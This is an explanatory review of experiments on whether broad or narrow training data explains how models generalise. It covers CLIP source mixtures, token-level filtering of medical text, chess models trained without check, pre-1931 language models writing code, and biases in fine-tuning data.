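If variety taught CLIP to handle unfamiliar pictures, training on a mixture of sources should make it more robust than training on any one of them. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six sources of captioned images: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two general web collections. No source was best for every distribution shift. Training on Shutterstock worked best for sketches, while training on Reddit worked best for objects shown at odd angles or against unusual backgrounds.

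Mixing the sources gave lower effective robustness than training on the better source alone. With the total fixed at 15 million images, a model trained on equal parts of Flickr and LAION, one of the web collections, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. Changing the mixing ratio moved the result smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million images still gave a result in between, so having fewer images from the better source did not explain the mixture's lower robustness.

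Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one of the two sources. The average had about the same effective robustness as a single model trained on the mixture, so the mixed model showed no sign of a general skill that the single-source models lacked. This agrees with the evidence that training data largely determines a language model's loss-to-loss curve.

Dilution here means a loss of robustness at a given accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a mixed model trained on twice as many images can still get more answers right on both tests. The sources were also mixtures of styles, so the experiment can't show which images made a source useful for sketches.

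### Language models with a subject left out

The closest equivalent for text is to leave a subject out of pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from educational web pages while trying to keep biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they removed whole medical documents. In another, they used a small classifier to identify individual medical tokens and replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

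At the largest size, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. One filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text as much as cutting an unfiltered model's compute by a factor of about 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of only about 30, probably because many medical phrases remained in documents about other things. The effect of both methods grew with model size, so further general training did not make up for the missing medical text.

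Stray text is a serious problem for any experiment that filters training data to test generalisation. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short French passages in English documents. If a model trained on filtered data still does well, it may have learned from relevant text that the filter missed.

Medical exams are also a hard test of generalisation because they depend heavily on facts. Training a model on history texts won't teach it which drug treats malaria. A skill that follows from more general rules is more likely to transfer between subjects.

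### Chess without check

Marosi and Antal (2026) tested such a skill in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* by training transformers to predict moves in chess games. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must respond to the threat. Some of the models were trained only on games without checks. At their first check, these models' highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

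Responding to check requires recognising the legal replies as well as choosing a good one. In another version, the training games still included checks, but the replies never counted towards the loss. That model gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Its loss on these positions would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about check, yet it ranked the legal replies nearly as well as the normal model did. The evidence for coverage can therefore depend on whether the test measures loss or the ranking of legal replies.

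A stricter test compared the same two moves in a pair of positions, with each move legal in only one of them. A model that ignored the board would never get both positions right. Models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, while ordinary models did so for 93% to 97%. Most, but not all, of the ordinary models' skill on this test therefore came from other positions.

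Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for what happens when only a fraction *f* of the replies to check count towards the loss:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

The odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of one that leaves the king under attack. All the models are compared at the same loss on the rest of the data. Suppose the odds are 70 to 1 with all the examples (a 99% probability of a legal reply) and 1 to 1 with none (50%). With a tenth of the examples, the odds would be 7.9 to 1 (89%).

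The ratio of odds(0) to odds(1) measures how much the other data contributes. It fell from about 0.13 to 0.014 as the models improved, because the lead of models with direct examples grew. This would explain why the medical gap widened with scale. Without fitted constants, the formula worked well for chess and for naming countries' capitals, but was much less accurate for most of the other skills tested.

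### Text from before computers

Researchers can leave out everything written after a certain date instead of having to define a subject to leave out. For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and another with the same architecture on modern web pages. They tested whether each model in a series of such pairs could write short Python programs after seeing a few example programs in the input.

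The historical models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, even with 100 attempts per problem, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This success was very limited, but it was in a domain far from the training data.

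The comparison has two weaknesses. Old books and newspapers contain many scanning errors, which make training less efficient, so the lack of code in the training data isn't the only disadvantage. The 13-billion-parameter model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later text got through the date filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with a benchmark of 2,344 historical events, which tests whether its 7-billion-parameter model contains information from after its cutoff date.

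### Biases in the fine-tuning data

Broad pretraining can also fail when the test contains nothing new, because fine-tuning may teach the model a misleading pattern. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within that data.

They prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs with the score

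w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

where x₁ indicates whether the photograph was taken indoors and x₂ whether it was taken at night. If every fine-tuning photograph was taken by day, x₂ is always 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ keeps the value it had after pretraining, and that value determines how the classifier handles photographs taken at night. But w₁ ends up at the value that best fits the fine-tuning data, wherever it started. If most cats in that data are indoors and most dogs outdoors, the classifier will learn to rely on the setting, however good its pretraining was.

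Large networks don't separate so neatly, but they behaved similarly. In one set of tests, a colour tint matched the correct class during fine-tuning but not during testing. Pretraining gave image models almost no extra effective robustness to this change compared with training from scratch, but it gave them much more when the test images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from the fine-tuning data.

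An experiment on hair colour shows how the two effects can work together. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so classifiers learn to use gender as a clue and do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on the whole collection hardly helped. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of 64 images from 32 photographs of women and a copy of each, edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning on these gave high accuracy and much better robustness, even though the set contained no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy.

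This result doesn't settle the dispute about coverage, because men were absent only from the fine-tuning data, and CLIP had probably seen many blond men in its pretraining data from the web. It does show that the fine-tuning data still needs checking even when the pretraining mixture is broader. This may not apply when the fine-tuning data includes a few counterexamples to the misleading pattern, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which pretrained language models generalised better from such examples.

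### Learning a new domain from less data

Coverage can't explain everything in the CLIP results, because some of what the models learned from natural images clearly carried over to renditions. The natural-only model got 17.8% of renditions right on tests with about 200 to 1,000 classes, where guessing would score 0.5% at most. More importantly, models that had trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. A model can learn what a zebra looks like from photographs, so it only has to learn from drawings how they differ from photographs. Renditions were still much more useful per image than natural images.

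Marosi and Antal tested whether earlier training had prepared the models for the missing chess examples in particular or helped them learn anything new faster. They first returned those examples to the training loss. From the most advanced checkpoints, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% including some preparatory training on other data. The team then repeated the experiment with a false rule, made by scrambling the correct moves in a fixed way. New models learned the true and false rules equally fast, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one, so their earlier training had prepared them for the true rule in particular.

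The same happened with text. A 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to predict the names of capital cities later learned the true capitals with a twelfth of the tokens it needed for scrambled ones. Another model of that size was trained on data from which 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust had been removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model trained on unfiltered data with the same loss on other text. After the documents were restored, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach that accuracy.

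The historical models may be another example. *talkie-1930-coder* (2026), which the developer ricdomolm made by fine-tuning the pre-1931 model for software engineering, solved 4.5% of the problems on a software benchmark. The web-trained equivalent, *talkie-web-coder*, solved 5.8%, a difference about the size of the stated margins of error. But both scores are so low that the benchmark may have been too hard to show much benefit from seeing code in pretraining.

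Transfer in chess was also fairly narrow. When Marosi and Antal stopped training the models on a related kind of position, in which the king was safe but a careless move would expose it, the other data's estimated contribution fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions cut it by 19% to 33%. Additional training on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, raised the probability of a legal reply to other knight checks from 57% to 90%, but didn't help in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

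Together, these experiments suggest that broad training greatly reduces the amount of data a model needs from a new domain but seldom removes the need entirely. Much of the reduction seems to come from related data in the training set, so coverage of the test cases is a matter of degree.

### What a decisive test on a language model would need

None of these language-model experiments varied the breadth of the data left after a subject was removed. They show how removing a subject affects a model, but not whether a broad mixture prepares a model for that subject better than a narrow one. A decisive test would train models on narrow and broad mixtures, each with and without the target domain, using the same number of tokens and the same compute. If the broad mixture's advantage disappeared when the target data was removed, coverage would be the better explanation.

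The experimenters should also remove data in stages. For Rust, they could first remove Rust, then similar languages such as C++, then all code. A sharp drop at the second stage would mean that the model had relied on the similar languages. To deal with any Rust text that remains, they could filter individual tokens and train a few extra models with small, known amounts of Rust added back. The extra models would show how much of the remaining ability a given amount of leftover Rust could explain.

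The test tasks should depend on rules that a model could work out, or on information supplied in the input, since no model can deduce arbitrary facts. The experimenters would have to measure how the model ranks possible answers as well as its loss, because the chess models did much better on ranking than on loss. They should test each model with no target data, with examples in the input, and after fine-tuning on measured amounts of target data. They should also include a scrambled version of the task, to distinguish preparation for that specific task from faster learning in general.

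All of this would have to be repeated at several model sizes, because a result from a single size could make either explanation look stronger than it is. In the experiments so far, larger models fell further behind when they lacked a domain's data, but models also needed less of that data to catch up as their general training progressed.
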